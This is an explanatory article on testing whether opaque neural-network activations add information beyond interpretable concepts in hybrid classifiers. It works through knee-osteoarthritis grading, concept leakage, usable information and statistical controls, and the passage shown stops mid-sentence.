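# Do opaque deep-network features add information to a classifier built on interpretable features?

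## Interpretable and opaque features in one classifier

A classifier takes measurements of a case, called features, and returns a predicted label. Interpretable features have a meaning that a person can state and check, such as the presence of a bone spur on an X-ray. Opaque features come from the inner layers of a neural network as long lists of numbers, which may predict well even though no single number has an agreed meaning. A hybrid classifier uses both kinds. Comparing two accuracy figures is often not enough to determine whether the opaque features contribute anything that the interpretable ones don't already supply.

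*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Each observation is one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity from 0 to 4. Radiologists also recorded individual findings, and Koh and colleagues kept ten of them: bone spurs and hardening of the bone, each on the inner and outer side of both the thighbone and the shinbone, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer side. They dropped eight others, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays.

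The classifier can also take a second input, a vector of activations, which are the numbers a deep network computes at one of its layers when it processes the X-ray. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) built almost exactly this in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, with up to 64 extra units beside the ten findings. The review *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists a more loosely related model, published by Tiulpin and colleagues in 2019, that combined a network's analysis of the X-ray with clinical data to predict how the grade would change over 60 months.

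The ten findings are interpretable features, or concepts, denoted C. The activations are opaque features, denoted Z. Researchers call a layer's vector of activations an embedding when it serves as a general-purpose summary of the input. Y is the label, here the grade, and X is the raw image.

Koh and colleagues' own model, a concept bottleneck model, had no Z. It first predicts the findings from the image, ĉ = g(x), and then predicts the grade from those findings alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). Koh and colleagues trained it in three ways: f and g separately, with f learning from the radiologists' findings; g first and then f on g's outputs; or both together. Because the predicted grade depends only on the findings, a radiologist can overwrite one and read off the new grade, which researchers call an intervention. Correcting two findings cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

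A bottleneck of this kind can predict only as well as its concepts allow. If the list of findings lacks something that matters, the obvious fix is to also give the final predictor the activations Z through a second route, called a side channel or, in some papers, a residual. Koh and colleagues recognized in 2020 that a side channel prevents anyone from cleanly changing a single concept, because the activations may carry another version of that concept that the correction doesn't change.

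Developers, researchers and auditors have different reasons to ask whether the side channel adds information. A developer may need to justify an opaque component, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does by showing that performance falls without one. A researcher may be looking for concepts that nobody has written down. If Z separates knees with identical findings, the image may hold a further sign of severity that a radiologist could name. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that adds residual directions first and then tries to match them to further human concepts. An auditor worries that a model presented as concept-based uses something else to decide. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of a bird-photograph benchmark, fits a linear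 classifier to the model's concept scores and subtracts its accuracy from the model's. It treats a positive difference, or "bypass gap", as a sign that information reaches the prediction without passing through the concepts, though a linear classifier can also fall short because the model combines its scores in a non-linear way.

### Three ways to join the two sets

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, fit the existing designs into one formula:

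p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z), summed over all values of c and z

The first two factors map the image to concepts and opaque features, and the last one combines them. In many models the network outputs a single c and a single z for each image, so the sum reduces to one evaluation of the last factor. The designs differ mainly in the form of that factor.

The plainest choice is to concatenate, that is, to lay the two vectors end to end and fit one predictor on the result:

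ŷ = f(c, z)

Joint training minimises the error on the grade plus a weighted error on the findings. The units of z have no targets of their own, so they take whatever values lower the error on the grade, and may duplicate the findings. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that, in a toy dataset, a free unit meant for a missing concept did not reliably learn it and sometimes held information about the labelled concepts instead. Marcou and colleagues accept such overlap and try to use it. They still concatenate the concepts and the residual, but they also estimate how the two vary together, so that correcting a concept also shifts the correlated part of z.

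Another design fits the concepts first. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, train an interpretable predictor f on the concept scores, freeze it, and only then train a second predictor r on the whole embedding to make up f's errors:

ŷ = f(c) + r(z), where only r changes in the second stage

The concept model f first captures the signal that both feature sets share, as far as it can express it. Because f then stays fixed, deleting r recovers the concept-only model exactly, which is not possible with a concatenated model. But freezing f does not restrict r to information the concepts lack, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues concede that r may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

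In the remaining family the concepts act on Z, or Z acts on the concepts, before any prediction takes place. The gated version comes from *Concept Embedding Models* (2022). For every concept i the network computes two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability:

mᵢ = cᵢ · zᵢ⁺ + (1 − cᵢ) · zᵢ⁻, then ŷ = f(m₁, …, mₖ)

If the network puts the probability of a bone spur at 0.8, the predictor receives 0.8 times the "present" vector plus 0.2 times the "absent" vector. *Concept Embedding Models* presents this as making the label depend completely on the concepts. Debot and Marra class the same vectors as a side channel, and the formula supports their classification, because even when the probability is 1, the "present" vector differs from one X-ray to the next and can carry any other information in the image.

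Rule-selecting models keep Z out of the final step altogether. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) the embeddings serve only to write a logic rule, which the model then evaluates on the concepts' truth values. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, have a network choose from a learned rulebook. For definite concept values the prediction is

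p(y = 1 | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · ruleₛ(c)

where ruleₛ(c) is 1 if rule s holds for the concepts and 0 if it does not. A rule for severe arthritis might read "joint space narrow and bone spur present". Anyone can read it, and yet the choice of rule can smuggle in the whole answer. Debot and colleagues prove this with three rules: "always yes", "yes if every concept is present" and "yes if every concept is absent". A selector that wants a yes picks "always yes". If it wants a no, it picks whichever of the other two happens to be false for the case at hand. The concepts then decide nothing, although each prediction comes with a valid logical derivation. To counter this, Debot and colleagues push the learned rules to resemble the concept patterns of the cases they apply to.

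### Recorded concepts and predicted concepts

In these formulas, c can stand for findings that a radiologist recorded or findings that a network predicted from the same image that produced Z. A test of Z can show different things in the two cases.

Recorded findings are measured separately from the image and can hold information that it lacks. Some joint-space grades in the knee data are fractions, such as 1.2 or 1.4, that mark change over time. Nobody could read these fractions off a single X-ray, so Koh and colleagues dropped them. The findings also have gaps that depend on the label. Apart from joint-space narrowing, radiologists assessed them only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. The zeros therefore partly reflect the grade. They also make most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees,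 so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. If they had kept the grades separate, a network's activations could easily have added information to the findings purely because of how the study kept its records.

Predicted findings and Z are both functions of the X-ray image, so neither can contain information about the grade that the image lacks. The test therefore compares two summaries of the same image. If the network computes the findings from the activations used as Z, the findings are also a function of Z, and the test can show only whether reducing Z to ten numbers discards useful information about the grade.

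In Zabounidis and colleagues' knee experiments, the concept-only model graded 69% of knees correctly from predicted findings and 96% from the radiologists' findings. Adding an unconstrained residual raised the 69% to 72%. This gain may come from compensating for some of the findings that the network misread, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the radiologists' list lacks a sign of arthritis.

Predicted concepts can also contain too much information. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to output the probabilities of a handwritten digit being a 4 or a 5, using a dataset that contained neither. A second network, given only those two probabilities, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy. The true concept labels were "no" for every digit, so they could have given only 50%. Researchers call this extra information leakage. When C consists of leaky scores, a test may find that Z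 adds nothing because C already contains part of Z's signal.

### Information and log-loss

Accuracy is a crude measure here, and most of the theory uses mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose there are 100 knees, 50 severe and 50 mild. With no other information, a knee is equally likely to be either, so its grade has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that 40 of the severe knees and 10 of the mild ones have a bone spur. Among the 50 knees with a spur, 80% are severe, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.8·log₂ 0.8 − 0.2·log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. It is the same for the 50 knees without a spur, of which 20% are severe. The mutual information between spur and grade is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, whereas correlation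 can miss a non-linear relationship.

Log-loss connects this to classifiers. It scores a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true outcome. A classifier that assigns 80% to "severe" for every knee with a spur pays 0.32 bits for a severe knee and 2.32 bits for a mild one. Four-fifths of the first plus one-fifth of the second comes to 0.72 bits, the same figure as before, because the lowest average log-loss attainable with a set of features equals the uncertainty that those features leave. The added information is therefore a difference between two losses:

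I(Y; Z | C) = lowest log-loss using C − lowest log-loss using C and Z

Suppose one opaque activation splits the 50 knees with spurs into 25 that are all severe and 25 of which 15 are severe, and is useless for the rest. The log-loss among knees with spurs drops from 0.72 to 0.49 bits, so the activation adds about 0.12 bits of information averaged over all 100 knees. Accuracy stays at 80 of 100 because "severe" is still the better guess in both halves of the spur group.

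*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls a concept set C complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero. Activations computed from X can add almost no information about Y to a complete set. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete sets typical in real data, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

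### Added information, reliance and legitimacy

I(Y; Z | C) is a property of the data, not a measure of how much a particular trained classifier relies on Z. Researchers measure reliance by replacing or removing one set of features and recording how much the predictions change.

A classifier can rely heavily on opaque features that add no information. Debot and Marra give a minimal example in which the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label, but a linear classifier cannot compute it from them. If the side channel supplies "first without second" and "second without first", the linear classifier can simply add these, and it will depend on Z for information already in C. Zabounidis and colleagues found a similar reliance on the knee data. Feeding random residuals to the hybrid that had gained three points cut its accuracy from 72% to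 46%.

A classifier can also make little use of an informative feature, even an interpretable one. *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a knee-grading system built on named findings, identified 88% of grade 4 knees, but none when its developers removed the joint-space evidence. Zeroing the inputs for bone hardening changed almost nothing. Bone hardening may still be informative about the grade, but the system hardly uses it when the other findings are present.

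Opaque features can also add information that a classifier should not rely on. If hospitals with sicker patients use an older X-ray machine and the activations encode the machine's image noise, Z adds information about the grade in the collected data. The classifier may rely on this cue, known as a shortcut, but the cue fails when a hospital replaces its equipment. Espinosa Zarlenga takes the danger seriously but attributes it to deep networks in general, not to concept-based models in particular. That is a fair account of its origin, but in a hybrid, a shortcut can enter through the side channel without showing up among the concepts. Log-loss on X-rays from the same hospitals cannot expose the shortcut, because it works there. Detecting it requires X-rays from elsewhere or someone who knows how the hospitals took the original ones.

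## What a gain from opaque features can mean

A shortcut is one of several reasons a classifier may predict better with opaque features added. Information theory rules out some explanations in advance, but telling the rest apart takes further comparisons.

### The chain rule

The information that C and Z together hold about the label splits into two parts:

I(Y; C, Z) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; Z | C)

To derive this chain rule, let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the label before seeing any features, H(Y | C) the uncertainty after seeing the concepts, and H(Y | C, Z) the uncertainty after seeing both sets of features. The left side is the total drop from H(Y) to H(Y | C, Z). The two terms on the right are the drop from H(Y) to H(Y | C) and the drop from H(Y | C) to H(Y | C, Z). Neither term can be negative, because extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average. Adding Z therefore never lowers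 the information available about Y.

The same total also splits in the other order, into I(Y; Z) + I(Y; C | Z). This helps when a network computes its predicted concepts, Ĉ, from Z itself. Anyone who has Z can then work out Ĉ, so I(Y; Ĉ | Z) = 0, and equating the two versions of the rule leaves

I(Y; Z | Ĉ) = I(Y; Z) − I(Y; Ĉ)

The concepts add no label information to Z, while Z adds whatever label information the network lost in reducing Z to concepts. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, describe the same one-way relation between a layer's input and output: the input holds all the label information in the output, but a layer that merges different inputs loses information that cannot be recovered from the output. Some gain over predicted concepts is therefore to be expected, even when the list of concepts is good.

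*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a study of language models, measures what Z adds to C by comparing a classifier trained on C with one trained on C and Z together. It also shows why training one classifier on Z, another on C, and subtracting their scores fails to measure this. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so the word itself is a good predictor of whether it serves as a noun or a verb. A representation that encodes the part of speech only for the ambiguous words would do worse on its own than the words, so the subtraction would give a negative number even though the representation supplies what the words lack.

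### Why accuracy can still fall

*Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012), a paper on diagnosing the sheep disease scrapie, contains a similar guarantee for errors. Adding a feature never raises the average error rate of a classifier that uses the true probabilities. A new yes-or-no feature splits each group of cases that the existing features cannot distinguish into two parts. Keeping the old prediction for both parts gives the old error rate, so choosing the best prediction for each part cannot raise it.

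A trained classifier has to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of cases, and every split leaves fewer cases to estimate from. Adding features may therefore lower error at first and later raise it, a U-shaped curve that *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) calls the peaking or Hughes phenomenon. *Rapid, Machine-Learned Resource Allocation* (2011) demonstrates it with a random forest, an average of many decision trees, that selected gamma-ray bursts for follow-up by telescopes. The researchers added columns of random numbers to the data, redrawn for each of 100 trials. A few of these columns noticeably lowered performance on held-out cases, even though random forests have a reputation for resisting overfitting. The dataset was small and imbalanced, so the drop may be smaller on other datasets.

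*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) connects peaking with double descent, in which error is highest when the number of features is close to the number of training cases and falls again as more features are added. Deep networks often supply hundreds of activations, so a hybrid classifier with a few hundred training cases may sit near the peak. Concatenation can also be a poor way to combine feature sets of such different sizes. *Supervised Classification* (2017) suggests training separate classifiers on high-dimensional genetic measurements and low-dimensional clinical data, then using a further rule to combine their outputs. If accuracy falls when a developer adds Z, the cause is the training or the sample, because adding Z cannot reduce the information about Y.

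### Information that a classifier can use

Mutual information also ignores how much computation it takes to use the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages hold a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, since someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who cannot break the code.

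Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a stated family of predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain shape. H_V(Y | C) is the lowest average log-loss that any member of V can reach using C. Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to several inputs, which gives the usable conditional information:

I_V(Z → Y | C) = H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, Z)

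If V contains every possible predictor, this equals I(Y; Z | C). For a smaller family, it is how much Z can improve that family's predictions.

Like ordinary information, this quantity cannot be negative, provided the family can ignore any input. A linear classifier can ignore Z by setting its weights on Z to zero. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a network with a frozen, random first layer cannot ignore inputs this way, because that layer mixes them before any trainable part receives them.

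Computation can create usable information but not ordinary information. Under the data processing inequality, nothing computed from an image can hold more information about the label than the image does. But a decrypted message is far more useful than the coded one, and a network's activations are far more useful to a linear classifier than raw pixels. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the computed feature makes existing information easier to use without adding to it. This also limits the earlier result about predicted concepts. If a network computes Ĉ non-linearly from Z, Ĉ may well improve a linear classifier that already has Z, even though I(Y; Ĉ | Z) is zero.

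A richer family of classifiers cannot raise either loss in the formula, but it can increase or decrease the difference between them. The difference shrinks if the richer classifier extracts more information from C and grows if it extracts more from Z. A claim that the activations add 0.1 bits is therefore incomplete without specifying the classifiers.

The estimate also depends on how well those classifiers train. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information about the label that predicted concepts add to the true ones, as a difference between two log-losses. On the same kinds of synthetic data, the size and stability of the estimates varied with the type of classifier. A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. Makonnen and colleagues attribute these negative values to noise and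 limitations of the implementation.

### Five sources of a gain

Suppose the hybrid classifier does beat the one that uses only C. Z may supply a concept that C lacks, or a finer or less noisy version of a concept that C already records. It may supply a function of the recorded concepts that the classifier cannot compute for itself. It may supply a shortcut. Or the gain may be due to chance or overfitting. Each explanation predicts a different response when researchers change one part of the comparison and measure the gain again:

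| Source of the gain | More flexible classifier | Better records of the same concepts | New cases from the same place | Cases from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | remains | remains | remains | usually remains |
| Finer or less noisy version | remains | shrinks | remains | usually remains |
| Function of the concepts | disappears | remains | remains | remains |
| Shortcut | remains | remains | remains | disappears or reverses |
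| Chance or overfitting | unpredictable | unpredictable | disappears | disappears |

These are idealised outcomes, and a real gain may have several sources at once.

#### A missing concept

Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a list of animal traits that omits "scales". A classifier restricted to this list will struggle to recognise reptiles, and activations that respond to scales would help it. Some omissions don't matter because a listed trait already implies the missing one. For black animals, a list that includes "black" doesn't also need "dark colour".

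Espinosa Zarlenga does not expect automatically generated lists of concepts to solve the problem. Classifiers built on them still tend to perform worse than opaque networks, and he infers that the lists lack information that the images contain. His inference is plausible but uncertain, because the gap could also arise if the network predicts the concepts inaccurately or if the final classifier is too simple to combine them.

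None of the four changes in the table should remove a gain that comes from a missing concept, so they can identify a missing concept only by elimination. To test for one more directly, someone has to guess what information Z captures, record it for every case and add it to C. If the gain then shrinks, the added information explains at least part of it. Whether that information counts as a new concept can depend partly on wording. The size of a bone spur is a new concept if C was only meant to record whether a spur is present, but many radiologists would call it a finer version of the same finding.

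#### A finer or less noisy version of a recorded concept

Let the label Y be a trait that half the population has. C is a written record of the trait with random errors in 10% of cases, and Z records it exactly. After reading C, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9·log₂ 0.9 − 0.1·log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

C therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label, and Z adds the other 0.469. Accuracy rises from 90% to 100%, a large and real gain, even though Z contains no concept that is missing from C.

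Recording the trait more than once would show whether the gain comes from recording errors or from a different concept. If a second person records the trait with the same error rate, and the two make their mistakes independently, Z adds only 0.258 bits to the pair of records. With a third such record, Z adds 0.138 bits. If the gain came from a different concept, recording the trait again would not reduce it in this way.

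Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how easily a variable can seem to add information when the confounder is measured with noise. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which disappeared after controlling for the recorded temperature. But when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt instead, a correlation of 0.33 remained, because the ratings captured temperature only roughly. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to add a significant signal beyond the ratings 92% of the time.

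Larger samples make this worse. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a standard test wrongly finds a separate contribution when its error rate should be 5%. When 80% of the variation in the measurements reflected the true value, a reliability usually considered acceptable, the rate rose from 7% in a study of 30 people to 25% in one of 30,000, even though they assumed much weaker correlations in the larger study. With more data, the test is better at detecting the part of the concept that the noisy record missed. A positive result then correctly indicates that Z adds information to the record, but it doesn't show that Z measures something other than the recorded concept.

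Predicted concepts are noisy records too. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares how much information about the label each predicted concept contains with how much its true version contains. More information in the predicted concept indicates leakage. Less indicates that the model has learned the concept poorly, in which case Z may only be making up for that error. In Zabounidis and colleagues' knee experiments, accuracy with the radiologists' own findings was 96%, so Z could add at most four percentage points. That 96% may be too high, though, because zeros were entered for unassessed knees.

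#### A function of the concepts that the classifier cannot compute

Debot and Marra's example, in which the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, shows how large a gain can be when Z adds no information at all. Logicians call this function exclusive or, written XOR. Let the four combinations be equally likely, and let Z consist of "C₁ and not C₂" and "C₂ and not C₁":

| C₁ | C₂ | Z₁ | Z₂ | Y |
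|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear rule on the concepts outputs "yes" when w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + b is above zero. To get the first row right, b must be zero or less. To get the two middle rows right, w₂ + b and w₁ + b must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is also positive. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, so the rule wrongly outputs "yes" in the last row. No linear rule can get more than three rows right, and "yes if either concept is present" gets three.

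With Z, the rule "yes if Z₁ + Z₂ is above one half" classifies all four cases correctly. Adding Z raises accuracy from 75% to 100%, but I(Y; Z | C) = 0 because the two concepts already determine the label.

The contrast is even sharper in log-loss. With only the two concepts, logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) does best by assigning 50% to each answer in every row, which gives a loss of one bit. With Z, it can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so Z adds one bit of usable information for this family of classifiers.

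The remedy is a more flexible concept-only classifier. Adding one product term is enough here, since Y = C₁ + C₂ − 2·C₁·C₂. With ten yes-or-no concepts, however, there are 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, so a flexible classifier may not learn the right function from the available data. Another check is to compare only cases with identical recorded concepts. Any function of the concepts has the same value for all these cases, so if Z still separates their labels, it must contain information that the recorded concepts don't.

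Debot and Marra point out that, on a task with a complicated rule, a simple predictor has to rely more on the side channel than a neural network would to reach the same accuracy. Choosing a simple predictor so that its weights are easier to read may therefore mean that more of those weights belong to features nobody can interpret.

#### A shortcut

A shortcut makes I(Y; Z | C) positive just as a missing concept does, because I(Y; Z | C) measures association in the population the cases came from. New cases can reveal the shortcut only if the suspected cue is no longer correlated with the label in them, as when a hospital replaces its old X-ray machine.

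Leakage can occur without shortcut learning, although Makonnen and colleagues classify it as a form of shortcut learning. If a list of concepts omits scales, activations that detect scales bypass the list, but they would still help to identify reptiles in photographs taken elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign.

#### Chance or overfitting

Adding the opaque features almost always seems to help on the training cases, because a classifier with more inputs can fit the labels at least as closely. Columns of random numbers would give it the same advantage. The gain from random numbers should disappear on new cases, although a small test set can show one by luck.

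Xu and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of error. When someone estimates the usable information in an input from N cases, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate differs from the true value by no more than

4R + 2B·√(2·ln(1/δ) / N)

R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise, and B is a cap on the size of the log-probabilities. With 1,000 cases, 90% confidence and a classifier that never gives an answer a probability below 1%, the second term alone is about 1.03 bits, more than the entire uncertainty in an evenly split yes-or-no label. The formula covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller, so it is of little use for certifying a small gain. It is more useful for showing how the limit changes with the number of cases, N. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does, so halving the limit takes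 four times as many cases.

### When the opaque features add nothing

A failure to find a gain is just as ambiguous, as the XOR table also shows. If C₁ is the only concept and C₂ is the opaque feature Z, C₁ alone gives no information about the label, but C₁ and Z together determine it, so Z adds a full bit. Yet logistic regression on both does no better than assigning 50% to each answer, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that Z adds nothing. Testing Z alone would also miss its value, because Z gives no information about the label without C₁.

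A more flexible classifier would find the pattern, but it needs more data. Xu and colleagues note that a family that is too simple may miss the relationship, while a complex one may overfit. With a small sample, the error from estimating hundreds of extra weights can hide a modest contribution from Z.

The network may also have discarded the relevant signal because its training did not require it. A network trained to identify the side of the body in an X-ray does not need to preserve signs of arthritis. If its activations add nothing to the radiologists' findings, the image may still contain much information that the findings lack, and activations from a network trained to predict arthritis severity might capture it.

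Even a network trained on severity may have learned too coarse a version of it. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations have the same information about a detailed label, they also have the same information about any coarser label computed from it. By the same reasoning, if Z adds nothing to C about the exact grade of arthritis, it adds nothing about whether the grade is high or low. The reverse does not hold, so a null result for "high or low" does not rule out that Z could help to tell neighbouring grades apart.

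Leaky concept scores can also hide a contribution. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) say that a component of the network holds only its own concept if it provides no further information about the image once the true concept is known. Ordinary training rewards the component for predicting the concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information. They observe that, in the worst case, a component could encode the whole image. Z could then add nothing to C, however incomplete the list of concepts. Repeating the test with recorded concepts instead of concept scores avoids this problem.

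A researcher can also check whether the test can detect a missing concept by removing a known one. Suppose the test shows no gain from Z when C contains all ten knee findings. The researcher can remove the findings on joint-space narrowing from C and rerun the test with the same activations, classifier and cases. If Z now improves the predictions, the test can detect a missing concept of roughly that importance. If Z still adds nothing, even though the concept-only classifier has clearly become worse, the original null result is weak evidence that the list of findings was complete.

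## Statistical tests of added signal

Before attributing a gain to any of these sources, a researcher has to measure it and estimate how much of it could be chance. Measuring the gain requires two classifiers, a set of cases neither has seen, and a record of which labels the deep network learned from.

### The procedure

1. Fix the family of classifiers and the metric before looking at any results. Both feature sets go through the same family, which must be able to ignore Z. Log-loss is the natural metric because differences in it estimate usable information.
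2. Split the cases into training, validation and test sets by patient, not by X-ray. The knee data hold several observations per patient on average, so a random split would put most patients on both sides, and activations that encode the shape of one person's knee could then give away the grade. With texts, the unit is usually the author. With data from several hospitals, it may have to be the site.
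3. Compute Z with a network that did not learn from the labels of the cases in question.
4. Tune the concept-only classifier as thoroughly as the hybrid.
5. Compare the two classifiers' log-losses case by case on the test set.
6. Repeat the whole process with new random seeds and new splits.

The third step usually takes the most work. Suppose the network that supplies Z was trained on the grades of the same knees used to train the hybrid. Its activations match the grades more closely on those knees than on new ones, so the hybrid gives them too much weight and does worse on the test set than it should. If the network was also trained on the grades of the test knees, the hybrid does better on the test set than it should, which produces a false gain.

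The simplest protection is to train the network on one group of patients, train the classifiers on a second and test on a third. If there are too few patients for that, a developer can divide the training patients into five groups, train five networks that each leave out one group, and take each patient's features from the network trained without that patient's grades (out-of-fold features). But the five networks don't share coordinates, so the seventeenth activation in one doesn't correspond to the seventeenth in another. The developer therefore reduces each network's activations to a number with the same meaning in all five, such as the log-odds of severe arthritis, and uses this score instead of Z. The score can lose signal that matters only in combination with the concepts, so a null result with the score is weaker evidence than one with the full activations.

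Unequal tuning can also produce a gain, as often happens when someone tries 50 settings for the hybrid but keeps the defaults for the concept-only classifier. Both classifiers should get the same number of attempts on the same validation patients. The hybrid also needs separate penalties on its two sets of weights, because a single penalty strong enough to restrain the weights on hundreds of activations may also suppress those on the ten findings.

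### A worked example

For each test case i, the gain is

dᵢ = ln p(yᵢ | cᵢ, zᵢ) − ln p(yᵢ | cᵢ)

where the two probabilities are those that the hybrid and the concept-only classifier gave to the true label. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Suppose there are 1,000 test knees from 1,000 patients, the mean of d is 0.020 nats and its standard deviation is 0.25. The standard error is 0.25/√1000 = 0.0079, and the 95% interval is

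0.020 ± 1.96 × 0.0079, or about 0.005 to 0.035 nats

The interval excludes zero, so the random choice of test cases is unlikely to explain the gain. But the gain is small. Since e^0.020 is about 1.02, the hybrid typically gives the true label a probability about 2% higher in relative terms, for example 61% instead of 60%.

Pairing makes this precision possible because some knees are hard for both classifiers, and subtracting one classifier's log-loss from the other's on each knee removes that shared difficulty. If each classifier's log-loss had a standard deviation of 0.6 and the researcher compared the two averages as though they came from separate groups of knees, the margin of error would be 0.053 instead of 0.015, and the gain would be smaller than the margin of error.

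The calculation also assumes independent cases. If the 1,000 knees came from 200 patients with five X-rays each, and the gains within a patient had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the mean would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The interval would then run from −0.003 to 0.043. Averaging d within each patient before computing the interval across patients accounts for this correlation.

Repeating the procedure with other seeds and splits shows whether the gain depends on one lucky training run, but it adds no new patients. Researchers often analyze the repeated results as if it did. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 studies in high-impact journals that compared classifiers by cross-validation, which tests a classifier on each part of the data, or fold, in turn after training it on the rest. In 97%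 of the studies, the researchers used a test that wrongly assumes the folds give independent results. The results are related because any two training sets overlap and every test case also appears in the other folds' training sets.

Zeng and colleagues measured how often the usual tests give false positives by comparing pairs of models with the same expected performance. They made two copies of a dataset, scrambled the same share of labels in each at random, and trained the same algorithm on both. Across 420 scenarios, the tests gave a significant difference in about 19% of comparisons, when the rate should have been 5%. Repeating ten-fold cross-validation 30 times raised the rate to 77%. A correlation of only 0.1 between folds makes the true variance of a ten-fold average 2.1 times what the test assumes. More repetitions make the assumed variance smaller still, so any chance difference in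 the one available dataset eventually looks significant. Zeng and colleagues propose a test that repeatedly splits the data in half and estimates the correlation from the resulting pairs of independent results. A researcher with a separate test set can use a simpler method, which is to average each test case's gain over the seeds and then compute one interval across patients.

### Controls

An interval above zero shows that the hybrid predicts better than this particular concept-only classifier. Five further comparisons narrow down the reason.

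Using a more flexible concept-only classifier removes any gain that comes from a function of the concepts that the original could not compute. If boosted trees on C alone recover 0.015 of the 0.020 nats, then three-quarters of the apparent contribution of Z was already available from the ten findings, and the original hybrid leads by only 0.005 nats. The uncertainty of this lead depends on a new set of paired differences. If their standard deviation is again 0.25, the interval runs from about −0.010 to 0.020, so there is no longer evidence that Z adds anything. The researcher should also give Z to the boosted trees, since they may extract more from it than the original hybrid did.

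Shuffling Z across cases before training preserves the number of activations, their ranges and their correlations with each other, but breaks their connection to the label. A hybrid trained on shuffled activations should therefore not beat the concept-only classifier. If it does, the gain comes from something other than Z's information about the label, perhaps unequal tuning or a mistake in the data handling. Shuffling Z after training instead measures how much the finished classifier relies on Z. Zabounidis and colleagues' test with random residuals was of this second kind.

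Adding random features of equal dimension measures the effect of the extra weights alone. Shuffled activations are usually the better control because they preserve the strong correlations among real activations, 64 of which may behave like far fewer independent columns.

Neither control separates new information from a repetition of the concepts, because shuffling also breaks the connection between Z and C. For that, the researcher can predict each activation from C and keep only the remainder:

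R = Z − m(C), where m(C) is the average activation among cases with concepts C

A linear m makes no difference to an unpenalised linear classifier, because C and R then allow exactly the same linear rules as C and Z. A flexible m can make a difference. In the XOR example, it predicts both opaque features perfectly, so R is zero and the gain disappears. If Z records the size of a bone spur and C only its presence, the variation in size remains in R. But the method removes only the average, so if activations vary more among knees with spurs than among knees without, the magnitude of R still partly reveals whether a knee has a spur.

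Finally, the researcher can train a classifier on Z alone. If it predicts as well as the hybrid, the concepts add nothing that this family of classifiers can use, and the hybrid is no better than an opaque classifier presented alongside a list of findings. If Z has no predictive value on its own but improves prediction when added to C, its signal lies in an interaction with the concepts.

### Likelihood-ratio and Wald tests

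Statisticians had tests for added predictors long before deep networks, and they still work when Z is one number. They compare nested models, meaning that the smaller is a special case of the larger. For logistic regression, the larger model is

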